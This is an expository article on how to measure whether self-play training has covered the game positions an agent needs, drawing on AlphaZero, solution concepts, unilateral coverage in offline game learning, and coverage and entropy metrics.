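# Measuring whether self-play training has covered the situations an agent needs

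## Self-play training and what it would mean to cover the space

Self-play trains an agent, usually a neural network, by having it play against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise. The agent generates its own training data, so nobody has to supply examples of good play. The level of play in that data rises as the agent improves.

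An agent that learns only from its own games learns only from the situations those games contain. If two copies of a chess program never steer into a certain kind of endgame, the program gets no training on that endgame and may play it badly when an opponent does steer there. A developer would therefore like to know whether the games included every situation that matters. Mathematical criteria for this exist, but each is relative to a region of positions, a probability distribution over positions, or a set of opponents, which the developer has to specify.

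### The self-play loop

The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It starts from a neural network with random parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

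Before each move, AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide a tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a possible continuation from the current position, favouring moves with a high estimated value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the estimates for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program turns the number of times it tried each move in the current position into probabilities. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's raw output does. The program picks a move from them, and then the other side does the same, using the same network.

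When the game ends, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p its move probabilities. The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the logarithmic term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The next games use the updated network, so the search starts from better suggestions and produces better targets again. AlphaZero went through 700,000 such training steps per game.

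Self-play training is no longer limited to large laboratories. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, said work that once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing power.

### Where the variety comes from

If both sides always chose the move they rated highest, they would play nearly the same game over and over, so the designers added variety in several places. The details are clearest for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that came just before AlphaZero.

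Some of the exploration comes from the search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. This favors moves the search has tried less often, but a move to which the network gives a very low probability still gets almost no bonus. To correct for that, the program mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root, the position where the search begins, with 75% of the weight on the network's probabilities and 25% on the noise. The search may then try any legal move, and it can still reject the bad ones. This exploration reaches the training data only indirectly, because the network trains on positions that occurred in the game, not on those the search only looked at.

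The more direct source of variety is choosing the move itself at random. For the first 30 moves of a game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count in the search, so that self-play reaches a diverse set of positions. After that it always plays the most-visited move.

It isn't obvious how long this randomness should last. AlphaZero's paper describes random choice throughout the game, but Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), from the volunteer project behind a similar chess program, notes that DeepMind's pseudocode stops it after 15 moves. The volunteers thought the limit might improve their own program's endgames, because random moves throughout the game had exposed their network to so many late blunders that it rated drawn positions too highly. Randomness brings in unusual positions, but it also distorts what the agent learns about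 ordinary ones.

A developer can also vary where games begin, although AlphaZero used only the normal starting position. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) sets out formally how the two policies, the rules and the distribution of starting positions together determine which games occur.

### Basic terms

A *position*, or state, is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including any history the rules depend on. In Go, for example, a player may not recreate an earlier board, so a move can be legal in one game and illegal in another even when the stones are arranged the same way.

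A *policy*, or strategy, is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each position. For example, "always play rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors. Depending on both players' policies, some positions occur often and others never. The *visit distribution* is how often each position occurs. If AlphaZero opens with the queen's pawn in 60 percent of its games, the position after that move has a visit frequency of 60 percent.

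A *best response* is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third.

*Exploitability* measures the distance from that condition. It is the amount a policy loses, against its best-responding opponent, compared with equilibrium play. Write V(μ, ν) for the first player's average result when the first player uses policy μ and the second uses ν, BR for a best response, and V* for the result at equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the exploitability of the two players:

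[V(BR, ν) − V*] + [V* − V(μ, BR)] = V(BR, ν) − V(μ, BR)

The equilibrium value cancels, leaving the gap between two best-response values. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. The opponent's average gain of 0.25 is the player's exploitability. If both players use this policy, the gap is 0.5. Some papers, such as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead report the average over players, which here would be 0.25, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Under either convention, the value is zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium. Finding a best response in a large game is hard, so practical methods mostly approximate it.

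*Generalisation* means acting well in positions that were not in the training data. A chess agent generalises if it learns to win with king and rook against king from many arrangements and then wins from a new one.

### Why training cannot visit every position

Connect Four, played on a grid of seven columns and six rows, has about 4.53 × 10¹² possible positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) estimates the figure for chess at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴, with an error of under one percent. The estimate comes from drawing two million random candidates from a set known to contain every legal position and determining which of them a real game could reach. For Go, *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives an exact count of the arrangements in which every connected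 group of stones touches an empty point, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ for the full-size board. That count ignores the history of the game, so the number of full game states is larger.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go. The table compares those numbers with the size of each game. The comparison generously assumes that no position repeats, that a chess game lasts 500 moves (counting each side's separately), and that a Go game lasts 722, the limit in AlphaGo Zero's training. The Connect Four row is for a hypothetical run as long as the chess one, with every game filling the board.

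| Game | Legal positions | Self-play games | Positions visited, at most | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | 44 million (imagined) | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 44 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 21 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |

Even in a children's game, a run of this length would miss more than 99.9 percent of the positions. Counting every position examined during the search would raise the totals by a factor of 800 at most. Neither that nor faster computers would make a difference for chess or Go.

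Self-play training works without visiting every position because the network generalises. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) explains that older game programs traversed the positions of the problem directly, whereas learning methods extract features from examples, and self-play methods also choose the examples. A developer therefore no longer needs every position in the data, but does need some reason to believe that the examples support correct play in the positions left out.

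### Three meanings of "covered"

When people say that training has covered a game, they may mean that the agent visited the relevant positions, that it learned to act well in them, or that no opponent can lead it to a position where it acts badly. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when another is false.

A visit is the easiest to show, since a developer only has to look at the records. Silver, Hubert and colleagues plotted how often each of the 12 most popular human chess openings appeared in AlphaZero's self-play games. All 12 appeared frequently. They also had AlphaZero play a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish from each opening, and AlphaZero won every match. The match results are evidence about what AlphaZero had learned, which the frequencies alone could not provide.

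AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can visit a situation in self-play long before it learns to handle it. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that the program understood ladders only much later in training, though its early games almost certainly included them. The network also trained only on the most recent 500,000 games. The shorter of two runs produced 4.9 million, so by the end most of the games the program had played were no longer in the training data.

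An agent that plays well in the positions that usually occur can still lose to an opponent who seeks out other positions. AlphaZero won its 100-game shogi match against Elmo, a champion program, by a wide margin, but it lost five games with one colour and three with the other. Shogi has no chance or hidden information, so at least one side can always avoid losing from the starting position. Since AlphaZero lost from both sides, it must have made at least one mistake.

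Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the claims more clearly. The game has only one decision, so any training run visits it immediately. But an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest self will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wherever training stops, an opponent can beat the agent every time, so its exploitability is as high as possible even though training has visited the only decision in the game. This is a known weakness of plain self-play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) contrasts it with algorithms that repeatedly compute best responses, which have convergence guarantees.

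Conversely, an agent can be safe without having seen most of the game. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, confirmed that the first player in Connect Four can force a win by opening in the centre column. A first player who knows how to answer every reply to that move doesn't need to know the positions that arise only from the other six openings.

Researchers can test whether a trained agent has exploitable weaknesses by training an opponent to find them. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on making self-play more stable, freezes the trained agent, trains a new opponent solely to beat it, and reports how often that opponent wins in Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small version of shogi.

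### The hundred positions that AlphaGo misjudged

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, has described how the team judged this in practice. AlphaGo had what Silver called delusions, which were persistent errors in evaluating a position that led it into mistakes. In an interview in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver said that the team had collected 100 such positions, and that AlphaZero, once trained, evaluated all of them correctly without special training on them. As the team ran more self-play, more of the errors went away. When they restarted from new random parameters, the same delusions disappeared in roughly the same order.

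This is good evidence that self-play can repair serious errors without anyone pointing them out, and the reruns make luck an unlikely explanation. But the set contained only gaps that the team already knew about, not a random sample of the positions an opponent might bring about, so a perfect score gives no error rate for the rest of the game. The similarity between runs is also a concern. If every run learns the same things in the same order, a gap in one is probably a gap in all of them, and repeating the training will not expose it.

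Silver's explanation was that an agent trained by reinforcement learning finds the gaps in its own knowledge and can then correct them. That works when a mistake makes one copy of the agent lose the game. But if both copies wrongly consider a group of stones safe, neither attacks it, the group survives, and the result appears to confirm their judgment. More games of the same kind may never produce the attack that would reveal the error.

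David Silver's predictions suggest that AlphaZero still made errors. In *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he expected a system trained a couple of years later to beat its predecessor 100–0, and he expected this process to continue for at least a human lifetime. That would hardly be possible if the predecessor made no mistakes. A talk from the University of Alberta (2024) cites evidence that AlphaZero still makes mistakes and proposes measuring them against databases of perfect endgame play. Other researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge.

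## Specifying which situations have to be covered

A developer has to choose a set of positions before measuring how well training has covered it. In a two-player game, the smallest reasonable set is the line of play that two perfect players would follow. A larger set adds every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays any legal move. The largest set contains every position that legal moves can reach, including those that arise only after both sides have blundered. In chess, the smallest set contains the positions from a single game, while the largest contains roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any training run to visit them all.

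### Weak, semi-strong and strong solutions

People who solve games draw almost the same distinctions. Solving a game means computing the result of perfect play and proving it correct. A *strong solution* gives the correct result from every reachable position, and therefore the best move. A *weak solution* gives the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. Some solutions don't include a strategy. For example, a short argument proves that the first player can win the board game Hex, without giving the winning moves.

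A weak solution guarantees the result of perfect play, whatever the opponent's replies. Its strategy must therefore include moves for positions that arise when the opponent plays imperfectly, but those moves need only preserve that result. If perfect play leads to a draw and the opponent blunders into a lost position, the strategy may still play for the draw, because a weak solution doesn't require working out that a win has become available.

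*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a solution between these two for finite two-player games without chance or hidden information. One player, the "optimal agent", always plays a best move, while the other, the "free agent", may play any legal move. Takizawa had in mind a program playing against a human. A *semi-strong solution* gives the correct value of every position that can arise when these two agents play each other, and a best move whenever it is the optimal agent's turn.

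The definition works from the end of the game backwards. Write M(p) for the legal moves in position p, and p·m for the position after move m. The value V(p), seen from the side to move, is the result if the game is over. Otherwise it is the largest value of −V(p·m) over all the moves in M(p), where the minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent. Let m\*(p) be a move that attains this maximum, chosen by a fixed tie-breaking rule if there are several. If the first player is the optimal agent, the region R_first is the smallest set that satisfies these rules:

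1. The starting position is in R_first.
2. If p is in R_first and the second player is to move, then p·m is in R_first for every legal move m.
3. If p is in R_first and the first player is to move, then p·m\*(p) is in R_first.

R_second follows the same rules with the players exchanged. The full region R is the union of the two, so that one solution works for a program playing either side.

The opening of Connect Four shows how R grows. The first player's best move is the centre column. After one disc, R contains all seven possible positions, since the first player might be the free agent. After two discs, R contains the seven positions that can follow the centre opening, and the seven in which the second player has made the best reply to the first player's move. One position is in both groups, so R contains 13 of the 49 legal positions. Over the whole game, R contains fewer than one in ten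 thousand of the legal positions.

As Takizawa acknowledges, finding all the values in R_first is the same as strongly solving a smaller game in which the first player has exactly one legal move each turn, the best one. Every strong solution therefore contains a semi-strong one, and every semi-strong solution contains a weak one. R leaves out the positions that can arise only if both players depart from the chosen best moves.

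### The same region in learning theory

Learning theorists have asked what a fixed set of recorded games must contain for an algorithm to learn good play from it. For a single agent with no opponent, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) note in *Beyond Pessimism* that it is enough for the data to cover the optimal policy. The agent can avoid actions that rarely appear in the data, and no opponent can force it into unfamiliar situations.

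In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and compared three assumptions about the data. They count a pair of policies as covered if every combination of position and actions that can occur when the two play each other has a positive chance of appearing in the data. The three assumptions correspond closely to the three kinds of solution.

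| Assumption | What the data must cover | Closest kind of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Single strategy concentration | Play in which both players follow the equilibrium | Weak |
| Unilateral concentration | Play in which at least one player follows the equilibrium | Semi-strong |
| Uniform concentration | Every combination of actions in every position | Strong |

Cui and Du proved that unilateral concentration, which later papers also call *unilateral coverage*, is sufficient for learning an equilibrium and that no weaker assumption is. A learner needs both halves of the condition. It has to see how a strategy fares against every reply to know that the strategy is good, and how the alternatives fare against a competent opponent to know that none of them is better.

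Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, point out that unilateral coverage is demanding. If one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and unilateral coverage requires covering everything that agent could do.

### An example with one missing payoff

Cui and Du's proof that weaker coverage fails uses two small games. In each, a row player chooses top or bottom while a column player chooses left or right. The column player pays the row player the amount in the table, so the row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one.

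| Row player's choice | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 (not in the data) | 0.75 | 1 (not in the data) | 0.75 |

In Game A, left is better for the column player whatever the row player does. The row player's best response to left is top, which yields 0.25 instead of 0. The equilibrium is therefore top-left, with a value of 0.25. In Game B, bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player's best response to bottom is right, so the equilibrium is bottom-right, with a value of 0.75.

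The data contain top-left, top-right and bottom-right in equal proportions, and never bottom-left. Both equilibria are in the data, so single strategy concentration holds in either game. Unilateral concentration fails because bottom-left is one player's deviation away from each equilibrium. The games differ only in that missing cell. Since the payoffs have no randomness, more records would only repeat the same three payoffs, and no algorithm could determine which game it was in.

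If the learner guesses and outputs the equilibrium of the wrong game, the gap between the two best-response values is 0.75, whichever game is the true one. The learner can reduce this gap by randomising, but only by a limited amount.

Suppose the row player chooses top with probability p. In Game A, the column player can answer with left, which leaves the row player with 0.25p, or 0.25(1 − p) less than the equilibrium value. In Game B, the column player can answer with right, which leaves the row player with 0.75 − 0.25p, or 0.25p less than the equilibrium value. The row player's losses in the two games therefore add up to at least 0.25 for any p.

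The column player has the same problem. Suppose it chooses left with probability q. In Game A the row player can answer with top and receive 0.5 − 0.25q, which is 0.25(1 − q) more than the equilibrium value. In Game B the row player can answer with bottom and receive 0.75 + 0.25q, which is 0.25q more. The losses again add up to at least 0.25.

Over both players and both games, the total is at least 0.5, so the gap must be at least 0.25 in one of the games. If both players choose each option half the time, the gap is exactly 0.25 in both:

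- Game A: 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25
- Game B: 0.875 − 0.625 = 0.25

No learner can guarantee a smaller gap from these data.

Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns, as in chess and Go. Bottom is then like a sacrifice whose critical reply never appears in the recorded games, so the records can't show whether the sacrifice is the best move or a blunder.

Self-play differs from this setting because the agent can collect the missing data, but it may have no reason to, as with the group of stones that neither copy attacks because both wrongly consider it safe. If the true game is A but both copies expect a payoff of 1 from bottom-left, they settle on bottom-right, and only exploration can correct the estimate. An outside opponent who plays left reduces the row player's payoff from 0.75 to 0.

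When the data satisfy unilateral concentration, Cui and Du's algorithm finds policies whose gap shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. It makes cautious estimates for each player, assuming the worst about combinations that are rare in the data, and solves the game using those estimates.

The assumption is necessary in the general case, but some games can be learned with less coverage. For instance, if the data show that a player already gets the best result the rules allow, the learner doesn't need to know what that player's other moves would have led to. Cui and Du also leave open that a different kind of assumption, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, might suffice.

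### Defining the region without knowing the equilibrium

The middle region consists of the positions that can arise when at least one player follows the equilibrium, which training is meant to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call the assumption circular because a developer would have to already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it.

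This is a problem for checking coverage more than for training. Cui and Du's algorithm can run on any dataset without being given the equilibrium or a measure of how well the data cover it, and the result is good if the coverage is good. But the developer can't tell from the condition alone whether the coverage is good.

A developer also cannot safely reuse the region from a similar game. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared games such as auctions, where each player has private information, with versions in which both players see everything (*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage*). Hiding the information changes which policies are in equilibrium, and so changes what the data must cover. They constructed games in which the same data cover one version far better than the other, and showed that either version can be the better covered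 one. When they held the policy fixed and changed only what the deviating player could see, the coverage requirement stayed the same, so the whole difference came from the change in equilibrium.

Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium with a known reference policy. The data must then cover everything that can happen when one player deviates from the reference while the others stick to it, which a developer can check. However, their algorithm penalises each player for moving away from the reference, so it finds an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. This may be far from the equilibrium of the original game if the penalty is strong, but weakening the penalty quickly makes the guarantee worse. Their bound on the error contains the factor exp(ηm), where m is the number of players and 1/η is the strength of the penalty. With two players, reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1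 raises this factor from about 7 to nearly 500 million. The results cover only games with a single round of choices.

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, deal with the circularity by exploring the game until they can prove that they have seen enough of it. Their algorithm builds part of the game tree. Wherever it stops, it records a lower and an upper bound on the payoff each player could still get from there. In a game that ends in a win, draw or loss, −1 and +1 are always valid bounds.

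The algorithm then tests a candidate pair of policies. For each player, it calculates the highest payoff the player could get by deviating if every unexplored branch turned out as well as possible for that player. It subtracts the payoff the player's current policy would get if every unexplored branch turned out as badly as possible. If the difference is at most ε for both players, neither can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the unexplored branches contain. Otherwise the algorithm explores further and tests again. Zhang and Sandholm call the explored part of the tree, together with the policies, a *certificate*. The guarantee holds however the players act outside the explored part.

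The middle region is provably always enough for a certificate, and a smaller region is sometimes enough. In Connect Four, for example, the first player can force a win, so a certificate can omit that player's other moves because none of them can lead to a better result.

In some games, even the smallest certificate is enormous. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of repeated matching pennies, in which both players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. After each round, only one player learns what the other chose. For small ε, any certificate must contain almost the whole tree, because good play in this game is unpredictable and so rules out hardly any sequences of choices. The middle region saves a great deal in Connect Four, where perfect play can be a single move per position, but much less in games where good players have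 to randomise.

If the developer only wants to know whether one finished agent is safe, a simpler option is to use the agent's own policy in place of the equilibrium. The region then contains every position that some opponent could bring about against this agent. That region is well defined even if nobody has solved the game, but it changes with every update. An agent that learns to avoid a bad opening starts to reach positions from the opening it now prefers, and earlier checks may not have included those positions.

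### When the agent makes mistakes

R includes only positions that can arise when at least one side plays perfectly, and we can't assume that an agent still in training will do so. Suppose an agent moves first in Connect Four and makes the mistake of opening in an edge column instead of the centre. The game stays inside R as long as the opponent replies perfectly, because R also includes positions in which only the second player has played perfectly. Once the opponent makes a mistake too, the game may enter positions that a semi-strong solution doesn't contain.

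An agent can leave R without making a mistake. If several moves win, the tie-breaking rule puts only one of them into R, so an agent that prefers another winning move soon reaches positions outside R. Takizawa acknowledges that the size of R depends on the tie-breaking rule, particularly in Connect Four, where many moves share the same value.

A developer could allow for mistakes by enlarging the region, for example to include every position that can arise after one or two mistakes by the agent. Allowing enough mistakes makes the region the whole game. How many to allow depends on how often this agent errs and how much harm a bad reply would do after an error, so the number can't be determined from the rules of the game alone.

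Game theorists face a related choice. An equilibrium strategy only has to make deviations unprofitable for the opponent, so it may respond feebly to a move that a perfect opponent would never make. To select better strategies, theorists assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and look for equilibria that remain sensible as the mistakes become rare. They disagree about whose mistakes to consider. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, compares several answers:

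- In *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, every player may choose any action by mistake.
- In *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium*, only the opponent, described as a human playing a machine, makes mistakes.
- In *observable perfect equilibrium*, Ganzfried's own proposal, the agent assumes only the mistakes needed to explain what the opponent has visibly done.

These assumptions can lead to different strategies. In a simplified poker game, Ganzfried found that observable perfect equilibrium selected a single strategy where the older definitions allowed infinitely many. The assumptions also suggest different training, because an agent needs to recover from its own errors under the trembling-hand assumption but not under the one-sided one.

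### More players and shared interests

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium value against any opponent, so the region around that policy is worth covering. This guarantee doesn't hold when there are more players or when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Ganzfried notes that such games can have several equilibria with different values, and that following one of them guarantees nothing about the result, because the other players may be following a different one.

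The mathematics of unilateral coverage still applies to these games. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as necessary and sufficient for learning an equilibrium with any number of players. It also requires far fewer combinations of actions than full coverage. If five players have ten actions each and the equilibrium assigns one action to each player, the data need to include 46 of the 100,000 combinations. These are the equilibrium itself and, for each player, the nine combinations in which only that player chooses a different action.

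But the 46 combinations include only cases in which exactly one of the five players deviates. If two opponents deviate at the same time, whether by agreement or by accident, the game leaves the covered region. A developer who expects this has to decide how many opponents may deviate together, and each additional opponent makes the region much larger.

When players share the same goal, the main difficulty is often that partners may follow different conventions. For example, two cars that learn together may both learn to keep left. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria, but a car trained only with partners that keep left will fail with one that keeps right, even if its training covered every road.

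*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) therefore defines coverage over partners instead of positions. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the driving example, "keep left" and "keep right" would form a minimum coverage set if every partner followed one of those two conventions. An agent is ready for any partner if it can carry out every policy in the set and tell from a partner's behaviour which one is needed.

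Listing the best response to every possible partner is not feasible in most problems, so Rahman and colleagues approximate the set. They train a fixed number of pairs, each with a partner and a policy for the agent, and require each policy to do better with its own partner than with any of the others. This keeps the algorithm from finding the same convention repeatedly. Agents trained with these partners cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by earlier methods, and did so across a wider range of two-player problems. The developer still has to choose the number of pairs, and if there are more conventions than pairs, some conventions will be missing.

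### When the agent will meet ordinary people

In a competitive two-player game, R already allows for any human opponent, since the free agent may play any legal move. Human opponents add no requirements if the agent plays perfectly and the developer only wants it to avoid losing when it doesn't have to.

An agent may want to exploit a weak opponent instead of playing safely. Ganzfried describes a common approach, in which the agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and departs from it once it is confident that it can exploit the opponent's habits. Neither player is then following the equilibrium, so the agent has deliberately left the middle region and needs training on the positions that its exploiting strategy leads to. Those positions depend on the weaknesses it expects to find.

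A program that reviews games between beginners has a harder task. Most of the positions it reviews come after mistakes by both players, so R is the wrong region, and the set of all legal positions is far too large. A practical choice is to collect beginners' games and require good play in positions like those. Silver and colleagues did something similar when they tested AlphaZero from the 12 openings most popular with human players. The region depends on which games are collected, so a program that covered the positions in grandmaster games well might still misjudge those in beginners' games.

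## Counting the situations that training visited

Plaat attributes good coverage in self-play to a very large number of games and to the exploration in the tree search, but a developer can't tell from either how much of the relevant region the training reached. The most direct way to find out is to count the situations visited. The developer decides what counts as one situation, logs how often the training games reach each one, and compares the number reached with the number in the region.

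### Choosing what to count

The unit of counting can be the exact position, or the position grouped with its mirror images and rotations. In continuous problems such as driving, it can be a cell of a grid. It can also be a cluster of positions that a neural network represents with similar lists of numbers.

From the log, developers usually compute three figures. The simplest is the number of distinct units visited. The *coverage ratio* divides that number by the number of accessible units, as in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a paper on teaching robots and game-playing agents by demonstration. The *entropy* of the visit distribution measures how evenly the visits are spread:

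H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of all visits that go to unit s. Entropy is zero if every visit goes to the same unit. It reaches its maximum, log₂ N, if all N units receive equally many visits. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, so that environments of different sizes can be compared.

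Suppose a developer logs 100 games of Connect Four and looks only at the position after each player has dropped one disc. There are 49 such positions, and the log contains five of them:

- In 40 games, both players choose the centre column.
- In 25 games, the first player chooses the centre and the second the column to its left.
- In 25 games, the first player chooses the centre and the second the column to its right.
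- In 5 games, the first player chooses the column left of the centre and the second the centre.
- In 5 games, both choose the column left of the centre.

| Unit | Visited | Possible | Coverage ratio | Entropy (bits) | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 5 | 49 | 10% | 1.96 | 35% |
| Position, with mirror images merged | 4 | 25 | 16% | 1.46 | 31% |
| Number of discs in the centre column | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.22 | 77% |

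The same 100 games cover 10 percent of the possibilities if every position counts separately, 16 percent if mirror images are merged, and 100 percent if positions are grouped by the number of discs in the centre column. All three figures are correct, but the last one hides the fact that 44 of the 49 positions never occurred. Merging mirror images makes sense if the network treats them alike, but a network that has to learn left and right separately may have learned only one of them. The coverage ratio and the relative entropy can also move in opposite directions. Here, merging mirror images raises the coverage ratio but lowers the relative entropy, because half of all visits now fall on a single unit.

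An agent in a continuous world almost never returns to exactly the same state, so visits have to be counted in coarse units. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents to explore a 500-by-500-metre video-game map. They counted a location as new only if it was more than five metres from every location already counted. A shorter distance would have created too many points to track, and a longer one would have rewarded the agents too rarely for them to learn. The researchers estimated that the map contained about 25,000 such points, and the agents reached 90 percent of them in around 24 hours.

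That result is good for finding holes in the map, which was the purpose. It is weaker evidence that the agents had practised everything they could do there, because the count leaves out speed, direction and whether the agent is climbing, all of which the agents observe.

Clusters taken from the agent's own network have a more serious problem, because they make the measure least reliable where the agent confuses one situation with another. If the network can't distinguish a safe group of stones from a doomed one, it may represent both in nearly the same way. The two positions then fall into one cluster, and a visit to either counts as covering both.

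### How evenly the visits are spread

A coverage ratio can be high even when visits are very uneven. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, tested several methods in simple grid worlds. Every method visited every cell, but the entropy of their visits differed substantially because some methods kept returning to the same small areas. Some unevenness is unavoidable because an agent can often reach rare states only by passing through common ones, just as every normal game of chess starts from the same position.

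An entropy of H bits is easier to picture as 2 to the power H equally frequent units, which would have the same entropy. *StateCraft* (2026) reports 5,615 distinct states in recorded sessions of clicking through folders in generated file systems, with an entropy of 6.70 bits, equivalent to about 104 equally frequent states. In a separate measurement, the sessions opened 9.6 percent of the folders on average, but this ranged from 63 percent at the top level to about 1 percent at the seventh. A single average would hide a similar gap between openings and endgames, so the figures are worth computing separately for each stage of a game.

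Some researchers go further and train agents to maximise entropy. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) describes this as a principled goal for exploration when the agent has no other reward. The goal is doubtful for a game-playing agent unless the developer restricts it to relevant situations, because most legal chess positions would never arise between sensible players.

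An agent can also visit many situations that don't matter to its task. *CIG* (2026) compares exploration methods in small mazes, including one with irrelevant random distractions. In that maze, the method that rewarded even coverage had the highest entropy but almost never completed the task, because its extra visits went to the distractions. The same method did well in a maze without distractions where the task required reaching many scattered objects.

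### Projecting states onto a grid

When a state consists of many continuous numbers, even a coarse grid has too many cells to count. Five numbers divided into 100 intervals each already give ten billion cells. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure called *approximate pseudo-coverage* to get around this. It works as follows:

1. Run a batch of training episodes and store the states.
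2. Project the states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together.
3. Lay a grid over the projected points and mark each cell that contains at least one.
4. Repeat with the next batch, adding the newly occupied cells to the earlier ones.
5. Divide the number of occupied cells by the total number of cells.

Kusari calls the result a pseudo-measure because more is better but no value corresponds to complete coverage. The states visited in training set the grid's limits, so any part of the environment the agent never enters adds no empty cells, and the score can be high without it. The method also computes a new t-SNE projection for each batch. Since t-SNE doesn't assign fixed coordinates, the same cell can stand for different situations in different batches, which makes the running total hard to interpret.

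Kusari tested the measure on a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, choosing some starting states to fill gaps in coverage and others because they were close to starts that had scored well. Averaged over 50 runs, this method increased pseudo-coverage by 19.5 percent and reward by 42.3 percent after 1,000 episodes. The experiment doesn't show that the wider coverage caused the higher reward, because starting near successful states could have raised the reward by itself.

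### Reaching units against an uncooperative opponent

A developer might prefer to plan the visits in advance instead of counting them afterwards. *The Complexity of Coverage* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar, 2008) studies how hard this is for software testing, which it treats as a game. A tester tries to visit as many units as possible, while the system being tested makes some of the moves and may try to prevent this. The problem is to decide whether the tester can guarantee visiting at least m units, whatever the system does.

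They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known and that it is probably harder than NP-complete problems. It is hard because the best next move depends on which units the tester has already visited. With 20 units there are about a million sets of visited units, and each extra unit doubles the number. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, but exponential in the number of units.

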